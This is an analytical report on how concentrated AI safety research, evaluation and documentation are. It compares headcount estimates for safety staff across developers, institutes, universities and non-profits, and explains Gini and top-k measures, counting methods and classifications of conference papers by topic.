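# Who produces AI safety research and documentation, and why contribution is concentrated

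## What safety research and documentation consist of, and how concentration is measured

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and not harmful. It includes experiments on why language models mislead their users, methods for stopping a model from helping with a cyberattack, and tests of whether a new model could do serious damage. Documentation consists of the reports that developers publish about their own models and public records of cases where an AI system did harm. Most of this material is free to read, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others (economists call such things public goods).

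AI safety research has no agreed boundary, so any figure for who produces it depends on the definition used. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a very broad one. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis of articles up to 2023, ETO staff reasoned that no authoritative definition exists and trained a machine-learning model to identify anything broadly related to safety, security and similar concerns. Others count only work on the most capable models and the risk of losing control of them. A study of racial bias in lending software might well fit ETO's definition, but not the narrow one.

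### Four kinds of output

Research papers are the most familiar output. Other researchers build on them, and developers use their methods in training and testing. A paper takes researchers' time and usually computing power, and some questions also require access to a model's internals. "Paper" is used loosely here, since much safety work appears as blog posts and some is never published. Arb Research, a group that reviews the field, counts papers and blog posts but excludes privately shared documents, tweets, code repositories and chat servers. It acknowledges that its count mostly captures legible work on legible problems, the kind one can already write a paper about.

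An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs act as attackers to find weaknesses. Companies and governments base consequential decisions about releasing models partly on these tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Evaluators need well-made tasks, experts in the subject (such as biology or computer security), and access to the model, sometimes before its public release. Developers run first-party evaluations on their own models, and outside bodies run third-party evaluations. Outside red teams often have limited access, but they can notice things that insiders miss.

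Developers' documentation consists mainly of system cards, which are reports published with a model that cover its abilities, its risks and the results of tests. A model card is a shorter version. Customers, regulators and outside researchers read both. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It aims to assess the transparency and verifiability of the documents, not the models. Writing a card requires knowledge of how the developer trained and tested the model, which outsiders mostly lack. It can also be a large job. The card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, is more than 200 pages long, according to an outside review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The European Union's AI Act and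 a Californian law, SB 53, now require developers to disclose some information about risks.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Researchers look for patterns in records of incidents, and policymakers have discussed using them to decide which risks to deal with first. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors make these records. An editor starts from a public source, such as a news story or a court filing, and checks whether the event is already recorded. The editor then asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If not, the editor writes a neutral description of about 500 characters and tags the system, its developer, its deployer and whoever was harmed. This work requires someone willing to read many cases carefully,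 but not access to a model or much computing.

The outputs overlap. The system card that Anthropic published in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 draws on testing by METR, a non-profit evaluator, so the same work could be counted as both an evaluation and documentation. Incident records pose a similar problem. If ten newspapers cover one crash, the AI Incident Database will hold ten reports and one incident, so a count of reports partly measures press coverage.

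### Who produces them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They write system cards, test their own models and publish research. University groups, made up largely of professors and their doctoral students, write papers and build benchmarks. Among non-profits, METR tests models, while others do research or keep records. Governments have also set up institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which houses the secretariat of the international report above, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

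Funders pay for work that is published under other people's names. For example, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for Arb Research's review. Fellowship programmes fund newcomers to do safety research with a mentor for some months. MATS, one such programme, supported about 80 fellows with around 40 mentors for ten weeks in early 2025. Volunteers do peripheral work, such as submitting incident reports or fixing shared software.

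These categories describe roles, and one piece of work can involve several of them. For example, a fellow who is still enrolled at a university might write a paper with a foundation's funding and a mentor employed by a frontier developer. The paper could reasonably be credited to the fellowship, the university, the foundation or the developer, so anyone who measures concentration has to pick one or split the credit.

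### Top-k share and the Gini coefficient

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-k share, the fraction of all output that comes from the k largest contributors. Suppose five contributors produce 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 items in a year, 100 in all. The top-1 share is 60%, the top-2 share 80% and the top-3 share 90%. However, this measure does not show how the rest of the output is spread. If forty people producing one item each replaced the four smaller contributors, the top-1 share would still be 60%.

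The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. Line up the contributors from smallest to largest and plot the running total of their output. In the example the smallest contributor accounts for 5% of the total, the smallest two for 10%, the smallest three for 20% and the smallest four for 40%. This plot is the Lorenz curve. If everybody contributed equally it would be a straight diagonal, and the more unequal the contributions, the further it sags below that line. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. Halffman and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Is Inequality Among Universities Increasing?*, applied it to universities' publications with a formula equivalent to this one:

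$$G = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,x_i$$

In this formula, n is the number of contributors, T is their total output and $x_i$ is the output of contributor i, ranked from smallest output to largest. With five contributors, the multipliers 2i − n − 1 are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The sum is (−4 × 5) + (−2 × 5) + (0 × 10) + (2 × 20) + (4 × 60) = 250, and n times T is 5 × 100 = 500, so the Gini coefficient is 250 / 500 = 0.5.

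A Gini coefficient of zero means that all contribute equally. If one of n contributors does everything, the coefficient reaches its maximum of (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 for a large group but 0.8 for a group of five. To compare small groups of different sizes, Halffman and Leydesdorff multiply the coefficient by n/(n − 1). For a group of five, this raises a coefficient of 0.5 to 0.625. The correction matters when there are few contributors, as with companies that train frontier models.

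A single number cannot show where in the distribution the inequality is. Outputs of 48, 33, 16, 2 and 1 also give a Gini coefficient of exactly 0.5, but the largest contributor has 48% of the total instead of 60%, and the top two have 81%. Halffman and Leydesdorff therefore advise reporting the shares of top groups alongside the coefficient.

The Gini coefficient also depends heavily on who is included in the data. Adding five people with one item each to the original example raises the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.69 but lowers the top-1 share from 60% to 57%. A more thorough search can therefore make the same field look much more concentrated by one measure and slightly less by the other. This matters in practice because most sciences have many authors with a single paper, a pattern known as Lotka's law. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found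 a similar effect in citations at Princeton. The coefficient was 0.885 across all 5,973 scientists with at least one citation. It fell to 0.802 when they kept only the 2,454 with at least 500 citations and subtracted 500 from each total.

Merging or splitting organisations' entries in a database also changes the coefficient, even when nobody's output has changed. For example, a database may list a university and its hospital separately, or treat Google and Google DeepMind as two organisations in one year and one in the next.

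### Three choices that change the answer

How concentrated a field appears depends heavily on the counting rules, as an invented field of ten papers shows. Four of the papers are about racial bias in lending software. Each has a single author, and the four authors are different people at the same university. The other six papers are about keeping AI agents under human control. A researcher at a company wrote one of these alone and the other five with the same three people from a non-profit.

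Ranking the three organisations requires deciding whether the lending papers are safety research and how to credit joint work. Full counting gives every contributor to a paper one credit, while fractional counting splits a single credit among them. If the split is by author, the non-profit gets three quarters of a credit for each joint paper and the company gets one quarter.

| Papers that count as safety | Leader under full counting | Leader under fractional counting |
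|---|---|---|
| All ten | Company, 6 of 15 credits (40%) | University, 4 of 10 credits (40%) |
| Only the six on control | Company, 6 of 11 credits (55%) | Non-profit, 3.75 of 6 credits (62.5%) |

Each of the three organisations leads on at least one measure in the table. Full counting gives 15 credits for ten papers, and *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (Waltman, 2015) reports that critics often object that its totals do not add up. But one can also argue that the two methods measure different things: full counting shows how many papers an organisation took part in, and fractional counting estimates how much of the work it did. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, used full counting when it announced its 82 papers at a major machine-learning conference, listing every paper with at least one Mila researcher as an author (Mila, 2026). According to its *Frequently asked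 questions*, Nature Index, a ranking of research institutions, publishes both figures, as "Count" and "Share", and treats a large gap between them as a sign of heavy collaboration. In the example, the company has a Count of 6 and a Share of 2.25, while the university has 4 for both.

Fractional counting includes several methods. Splitting credit for the joint papers equally between the two organisations, instead of by author, moves the company ahead of the non-profit on the control papers, with 3.5 of 6 credits. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) identifies 32 distinct ways of assigning credit. *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (Egghe and Rousseau, 2025) treats full and equal fractional counting as the two ends of a continuum. Studies often don't explain their choice of method, although it could have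 affected the results of two thirds of the 99 publication studies in a sample Gauffriau examined earlier. An equal split is also somewhat artificial, since it gives the supervisor who commented on a draft the same credit as the person who ran the experiments for a year.

Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts people, organisations or money. By fractional counting over all ten papers, the company comes last of the three organisations, but its one researcher has 22.5% of the credit, more than any other individual in the field. If the company spent $2 million on salaries and computing, a foundation gave $900,000 to the non-profit and the university, and the university added $100,000 of its own, the company would account for two thirds of the field's funding. The foundation would account for 30%, though it would not appear in any count of authors. The Nature Index's tables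 of institutions likewise exclude funders that have no research facilities of their own.

### Concentration and scarcity

People who worry that "only a handful of groups work on AI safety" may mean that a few groups produce most of the work, which is concentration, or that the world produces little of it in total, which is scarcity. Top-k shares and Gini coefficients measure only concentration. If every contributor's output grew a hundredfold, neither measure would change, because both depend on proportions; Frahm and Shepelyansky make the same point about citations. Measuring scarcity requires a comparison with something outside the field, such as all AI research or the amount of work that the risks call for. ETO, for instance, reports safety's share of all AI articles separately from its list of the organisations that publish the most.

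Concentration can rise when a field produces more work and fall when it produces less. If the largest contributor in the first example doubles its output from 60 items to 120, the field produces 160 items instead of 100, and the top-1 share rises from 60% to 75%. If that contributor instead stops work, the field loses 60% of its output, while the top-1 share falls to 50% and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.31.

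## How many people work on AI safety and who employs them

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, according to an estimate by Stephen McAleese, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each organisation, counting part-time work as a fraction of an FTE. Around 600 of the FTEs are in technical work, such as studying how models function internally, testing them and making them harder to misuse. The other 500 are in policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, he estimated 300 technical FTEs and 100 in the other areas.

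80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, has published similar totals. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised its estimate from 300 to 400 FTEs. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes growth from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a larger estimate from 80,000 Hours, that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). That would still be a small field, since a single conservation charity, Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees according to the same passage.

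### How McAleese counted

For each organisation, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". The numbers do look like guesses, since 30 of the 66 active organisations in his technical table have a figure that is a multiple of five. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, at first appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader noticed, and it now has one row with 30.

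People who work at the listed organisations have said that some of the counts are too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group with 10 FTEs in the table, said the real number was about 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 in the non-technical table, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical table has only one Chinese entry, a group at Peking University, so it is probably a poor guide to safety research in China.

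Part of the growth since 2022 is real, and part comes from more thorough counting. A curve fitted to the new technical data rises by 21% a year, which would put the 2022 figure at about 340, close to McAleese's estimate of 300 at the time. But the new non-technical data rises by about 30% a year, which implies some 230 FTEs in 2022, more than twice his original estimate. McAleese does have one independent sign of non-technical growth. The number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, although listing an interest doesn't make someone a full-time researcher.

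### Who employs them

McAleese reports 604 technical FTEs at organisations that were active in 2025. The ten largest employers account for 287 of these, or about 48%:

- the UK AI Security Institute (50)
- Anthropic (40)
- METR (31)
- Google DeepMind (30)
- Apart Research (30)
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models (29)
- MATS, the fellowship programme (20)
- the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20)
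- Apollo Research, which tests models (19)
- Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley (18)

The Gini coefficient across the 66 organisations is 0.50, the same as in the invented field of five contributors described earlier, where the leader produced 60% of the output. Here the largest employer has only 8% of the workforce, and the inequality comes mostly from the many very small groups. Thirty-eight of the 66 organisations have five FTEs or fewer, and together they employ about a fifth of the workforce.

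Grouping the rows by type of employer shows how little of this workforce the frontier developers employ, at least on McAleese's definition:

| Type of employer | Technical FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta) | 90 | 15% |
| University groups | about 130 | 22% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| Non-profits, other companies and independent researchers | about 330 | 55% |

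Non-technical work is about as concentrated. The ten largest employers account for 51% of the 489 FTEs in that table, led by the European AI Office with 50 and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, with 40. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 10 each. Anthropic is missing from the table, although it also has policy staff.

### A larger count at the developers

One reader was surprised that McAleese had found so few safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In March, Olson (2026) published a much higher estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a column for Bloomberg Opinion. The developers declined to tell her how many safety staff they had, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on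 safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to the full column republished by Mint. The four companies had an estimated 11,000 employees or more, so safety staff made up a little over 3%.

Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 people to Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure. The gap is wider at the other companies. Glass.ai attributed the remaining 254 to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, while McAleese's figure for the first two is 45, and he does not list xAI.

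Much of the difference comes from what each count includes. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He estimated their size partly from their published research agendas and papers, so he could easily have missed people whose work stays internal. He acknowledges that many other employees may work on safety some of the time. Glass.ai included anyone who helps to align models with human values, keep them secure or stop them from sending users into psychosis. It also considered people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

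Anthropic's descriptions of its teams show how hard it is to decide who counts as working on AI safety. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that studies the risks of AI models but also develops the persona of Claude, the company's assistant. The persona work is arguably both safety work and product development. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how AI affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, and uses the findings to improve products. A broad count could reasonably include everyone on both teams, while a count of technical safety researchers might leave out the second team and some of the first.

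The two counts also use different units. A fellow on a ten-week placement is one person in a headcount but about a fifth of an FTE over a year.

Anthropic also grew between the two dates. Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) reports 2,403 employees in the third quarter of 2025 and 3,830 in the first quarter of 2026. It is a rather weak source that relays figures from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs. If safety staff grew at the same rate, McAleese's 40 would have become about 64. Growth would explain roughly 24 of the 79 extra people, and differences in definition and method would explain the other 55.

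### The companies' objections

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the Glass.ai figures were too low. Anthropic argued that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". It said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work mainly on making advanced AI less risky. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. None of the three gave an alternative number, and xAI did not reply.

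Anthropic's objection is plausible, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might work on a general training team and not mention safety on LinkedIn. Olson accepts that the analysis probably misses some staff. But it could also include people it shouldn't, because bug bounty participants are often outsiders and it is hard to tell from a generic job title what someone works on. The companies could settle most of this by publishing their own figures, and their refusal to do so makes the objection hard to assess.

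*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends tracking the number of AI researchers on each team at frontier companies, such as trust and safety or pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model). This is meant to detect whether AI is replacing researchers, but the figures would also show how many people each company assigns to safety. They would still miss safety work done within other teams, which Anthropic says outsiders overlook.

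Staff numbers are an imperfect guide to what a company produces. Olson points out that a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its prize-winning work on protein folding. She also reports that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how Claude should behave.

The developers' share of the field depends heavily on which count is used. Using Glass.ai's count of 373 instead of McAleese's figures for the same companies raises the technical total from 604 to 892, and the developers' share, including Meta's five, from 15% to 42%. The 42% is probably too high, because it applies a broad definition to the developers and a narrow one to everyone else. Some of the 373 may also do policy work. Including the non-technical table as well brings the developers' share to about 28%.

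### How many people the 2025 count misses

One commenter on McAleese's post noticed that his estimates for past years kept going up. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his new estimate for that year is more than 100. The commenter suggested that each update finds people who had already been in the field for years. If the current figure is off by as much as the earlier ones were, the real number of technical FTEs in 2025 was 50 to 100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200.

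This argument is weakened by the fact that McAleese had also changed his method. His old model assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. The new one assigns it its present size from the year it was founded, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. Another reader, who was around at the time, guessed that at most 30 people in the world were working on such risks in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. Some of the upward revision therefore comes from the new method and is not evidence about 2025.

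The rest of McAleese's revision supports the commenter, since he also added organisations he had missed. There is some direct evidence of undercounting too, as one reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. An undercount of at least 50% seems quite possible under Glass.ai's broad definition, but the evidence for one that large is weaker if only dedicated technical researchers count.

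Employers' shares depend as much on where the missing people work as on how many there are. If 300 of them were at small organisations or in university groups, the ten largest employers' share would fall from 48% to 32%. If all 300 were instead at the four frontier developers, those companies' share would rise from 15% to 43%.

### Newer figures from 2026

No comparable count of the whole field seems to exist for 2026, but several large employers have newer figures. The UK AI Security Institute, which has 50 technical FTEs in McAleese's table, now reports on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of roughly 100 employees in all.

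Changing the institute's entry to 100 raises its share of technical staff from 8% to 15%, and the ten largest employers' share from 48% to 52%. This overstates the change a little, since other organisations have presumably grown too; if the whole field grew by 21%, the institute's share would be about 14%. On these narrow figures, the institute employs more technical safety staff than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined did in 2025. With Glass.ai's figures for the developers, however, Anthropic has the largest share, at about 13% of the total, and the institute is second with 11%.

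The institute may well pull further ahead of other government bodies, because the British government plans to invest another £120 million in it, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which suggests that the American centre has about 30 people. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Some staff have also left. At the end of September, two of its teams, including the one that assesses frontier models, were not hiring, according to the careers page of its parent agency, NIST (2026).

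Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, according to The New York Times. McAleese's tables omit most of them, so his count probably understates the governments' share.

The largest change on the non-technical side is at the funder Coefficient Giving, to which McAleese gave 15 FTEs. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated list of grantmakers, gives it 70 and says that it includes only staff who focus on AI safety. Some of the difference may come from what each source counts, since McAleese classed the organisation under research. With 70 FTEs, Coefficient Giving would have about 13% of the non-technical workforce and overtake the European AI Office as the largest employer in that table.

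## Who writes safety papers

In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on its title and abstract, the model labeled each paper as mainly about AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or none of these. Safety meant work on the most capable models and on models that pursue goals nobody intended. The model labeled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers.

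Most of the growth is recent. The conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 (0.3% of all their papers), 101 in 2023 (1.5%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%) and 744 in 2025 (6.1%). In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 (8.3%).

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found almost the same trend in a separate count of 69,290 papers at ten conferences. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. The agreement between the two counts is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both used similar definitions and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. However, Silva and Oduro also ran samples through a model from a different family, and the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to either field.

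### Leading a paper and taking part in one

The team behind the three-conference count then searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model checked each match and chose the organisation that had presumably led the work. The ranking by leadership looks quite different from the ranking by participation:

| Papers led | Papers with any affiliated author |
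|---|---|
| MATS (48) | Google DeepMind (107) |
| Mila (46) | OpenAI (74) |
| Google DeepMind (42) | Anthropic (51) |

A company gets credit for leading a paper only if its own authors led it, so one DeepMind co-author among several university researchers is not enough. The rules are looser for everyone else. MATS gets credit even if a paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements, and the team admits that Mila received credit for some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. The left-hand column therefore gives MATS and Mila somewhat too much credit. The right-hand column shows how often company researchers join work that others lead. Google DeepMind, for example, led only about 40% of the papers it took part in.

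Each of these organisations accounts for a small share of the papers. The three in the left-hand column led 136 papers, about 6% of the roughly 2,300 whose full text the team could retrieve. The three companies on the right had authors on at most 232 papers, or 10%, and fewer if they co-wrote any. The three largest employers in McAleese's staff count have 20% of the technical workforce, but he counted only organisations with people dedicated to safety, while anyone can submit a paper to a conference.

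### Growth from outside the known organisations

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to an organisation or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers whose text was available had one. The number of papers with a connection grew thirtyfold, but the number without one grew faster, from 4 to 804.

Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the decline doesn't depend on them. About 600 of the 2,300 papers from all years have a listed connection. Excluding 2026, the count is about 450 of 1,350, so roughly a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025 came from or through the known organisations, twice the share in 2026. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

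Many researchers outside the listed organisations have taken up the subject, but some of them may have changed their topic less than it appears from the figures. Silva and Oduro classify a paper on fooling an image classifier as reliability research, but a paper on fooling a language model as safety research. A professor who has studied such attacks for ten years could therefore be counted as a safety researcher just by switching to language models. A new non-profit or university group that isn't on the list also counts as an outsider, even if it does nothing but safety research.

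### ETO's broader count

Authorship is much less concentrated under a broader definition. ETO defines safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems do what their makers intend with minimal side effects in real-world conditions, which includes robustness, explainability and bias. The definition ordinarily leaves out research agendas, so it would presumably exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda that shaped much of the later technical work.

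Using this definition, ETO found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. American organisations had authors on 30% of them, European organisations on 18% and Chinese organisations on 12%. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most. Tsinghua University, in fifth place, was the only top-ten institution outside the United States.

ETO has since published figures for 2019 to 2024:

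| Country | Articles | Share | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% |

The American shares before and after ETO's update, 30% and 21%, are probably not comparable. Thirty per cent of the earlier 45,000 articles is about 13,500, more than the 11,829 American articles in the newer data. The newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output was growing, so the number should have gone up. ETO must have changed its data or its classifier, or identified authors' countries less often. The growth rates are safer to compare because they come from a single version. In that version, Chinese and Indian output grew much faster than American output, even though ETO covers only English-language articles and so misses some Chinese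 work.

The shares imply a total of about 56,000 articles. Carnegie Mellon has the most, with 646, or about 1%. Tsinghua (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494) come next. Together, the ten most productive organisations have authors on at most 8% of the articles.

### Companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, such as language models, from January 2020 to March 2025, and uses a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. It divides credit for each paper among its authors.

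After this adjustment, the companies have 255 safety papers, or 17% of their generative AI papers, and the universities have 438, or 12%. A table in the paper's appendix seems to imply higher shares, 20% and 14%, but its totals of 1,272 and 3,140 papers appear to leave out the safety papers. Adding them back gives 1,527 and 3,578, the totals that Strauss and colleagues use elsewhere. By either calculation, the companies devote a somewhat larger share of their published research to safety than these universities do.

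The adjustment reduces the companies' credit by about a third, from 383 safety papers, and the universities' by 45%, from 795. The companies presumably lose less because their papers have fewer outside co-authors.

The companies also have far more influence than their number of papers suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have many more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, company papers average 78 citations and university papers 22. The data missed about 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper, on training language models to follow instructions, so the actual gap is larger.

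Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the problems that arise once people are using a product. They searched all the generative AI papers, whether or not they were about safety, for words connected with such problems. The table shows five of their eight topics, with each side's papers as a percentage of its own total:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
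| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

The companies publish relatively little on misinformation and medicine, and relatively more on hallucinations. Both the companies and the universities publish little on persuasion and addiction. All eight topics together account for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, a modest difference. The difference is larger for bias, which only the universities were still studying much by 2025, according to Strauss and colleagues.

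A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and companies may study these problems without publishing the results. The sample is also getting old. Strauss and colleagues stopped collecting in March 2025, and three quarters of the safety papers in the three-conference count date from 2025 or 2026.

### Does a small group narrow the agenda?

Critics of the field often say that a small, like-minded community decides what counts as safety and overlooks everything else. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that close-knit networks and shared jargon give the community influence but also risk creating a monoculture. Silva and Oduro argue more specifically that frontier developers, government institutes and non-profits have defined safety around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have left racism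 and other present harms to a separate field called ethics.

Published safety research is certainly narrow. In the three-conference count, four of the 17 topics account for 73% of the papers:

- interpretability (657 papers)
- alignment training, which teaches models to behave as people intend (457)
- adversarial robustness, which makes models resist inputs designed to fool them (298)
- red-teaming (286)

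Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, and only about 1% study people. About 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

It is harder to show that a small group caused the agenda to be narrow. If it had, the agenda should have broadened as outsiders arrived, but it didn't on Silva and Oduro's measure, which is the share of safety papers that mention harm to people. That share was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025, although the yearly number of papers grew more than thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025. The newcomers apparently chose much the same kind of work as the people already in the field.

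The rare topics also fit the theory badly. The three-conference count includes only 9 papers on control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to), 5 on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) and 3 on biological risks, yet these topics are among the central concerns of the organisations that supposedly set the agenda. Silva and Oduro are surprised that control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risks together account for just 28 of their papers.

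The kind of work that machine-learning conferences reward may explain more. A method for attacking a language model, with a success rate on a standard benchmark, makes a conventional conference paper, while a study of how a company might contain a model that acts against instructions is harder to score. The conference data can't settle this either, because much of the work on control and deception appears in preprints, reports and blog posts, which neither count includes. The dedicated organisations could also have an equally narrow agenda of their own.

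The result also depends on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro told their classifier to put social bias under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem, and they acknowledge that this partly builds in the separation of race from safety. They therefore also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract, regardless of the paper's class. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms. Some of the others were about safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English. This is better evidence for the charge, because a safety measure that harms its users seems to be a safety problem on any definition.

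*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) uses wider search criteria and finds a different agenda. It maps the terms in peer-reviewed safety papers and finds clusters around trust and accountability, and around controlling agents safely in uncertain environments. It treats the field as an extension of ordinary engineering safety. The narrow agenda is therefore only one part of the literature, though that part has grown quickly and now has considerable influence on policy.

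A small group could also shape the research agenda without writing most of the papers. Silva and Oduro took their safety topics partly from Anthropic's research recommendations, and argue that companies' safety policies influence which tests researchers build and which work gets funded. This influence is plausible, but counting papers by topic can't show whether it exists.

### Who writes with whom

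*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social scientists, maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single network, in which a chain of co-authors links any two people.

The researchers used betweenness centrality to find the people who connect others in this network. It measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose Ana and Carla have each written papers only with Ben. The shortest path from Ana to Carla runs through Ben, so he has a positive score and the other two have zero.

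Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors by betweenness, a measure of how often a person links others in a network. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career, for example from a university to a company. The researchers conclude that this small group keeps the field connected.

Part of this result is probably due to differences in how many papers people wrote. Someone with only one paper in the collection must have a betweenness of zero, because all of that paper's authors are directly linked to one another. An author generally needs at least two papers to appear as a mover, but the study compares movers with a group that includes everyone who wrote just one. A fairer comparison would be with people who wrote as many papers but didn't move.

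The three institutions that produced the most of the 200 papers were Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. They rank much lower on eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions whose partners are themselves well connected, and elite universities rank highest. The companies therefore seem productive but insular, which fits how little credit they lose in Strauss and colleagues' adjustment.

The selection of papers is the main weakness. The researchers wanted to represent what practitioners see as the canon, so they started from landmark papers, followed social media and online forums, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. One commenter pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers and that including similar programmes would add hundreds more. Another noted that around 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers selected.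 The researchers replied that every such sample reflects opinions and that selecting by keyword would cause its own distortions. They also accepted that universities might look too central, since fellows often give their graduate school as their affiliation.

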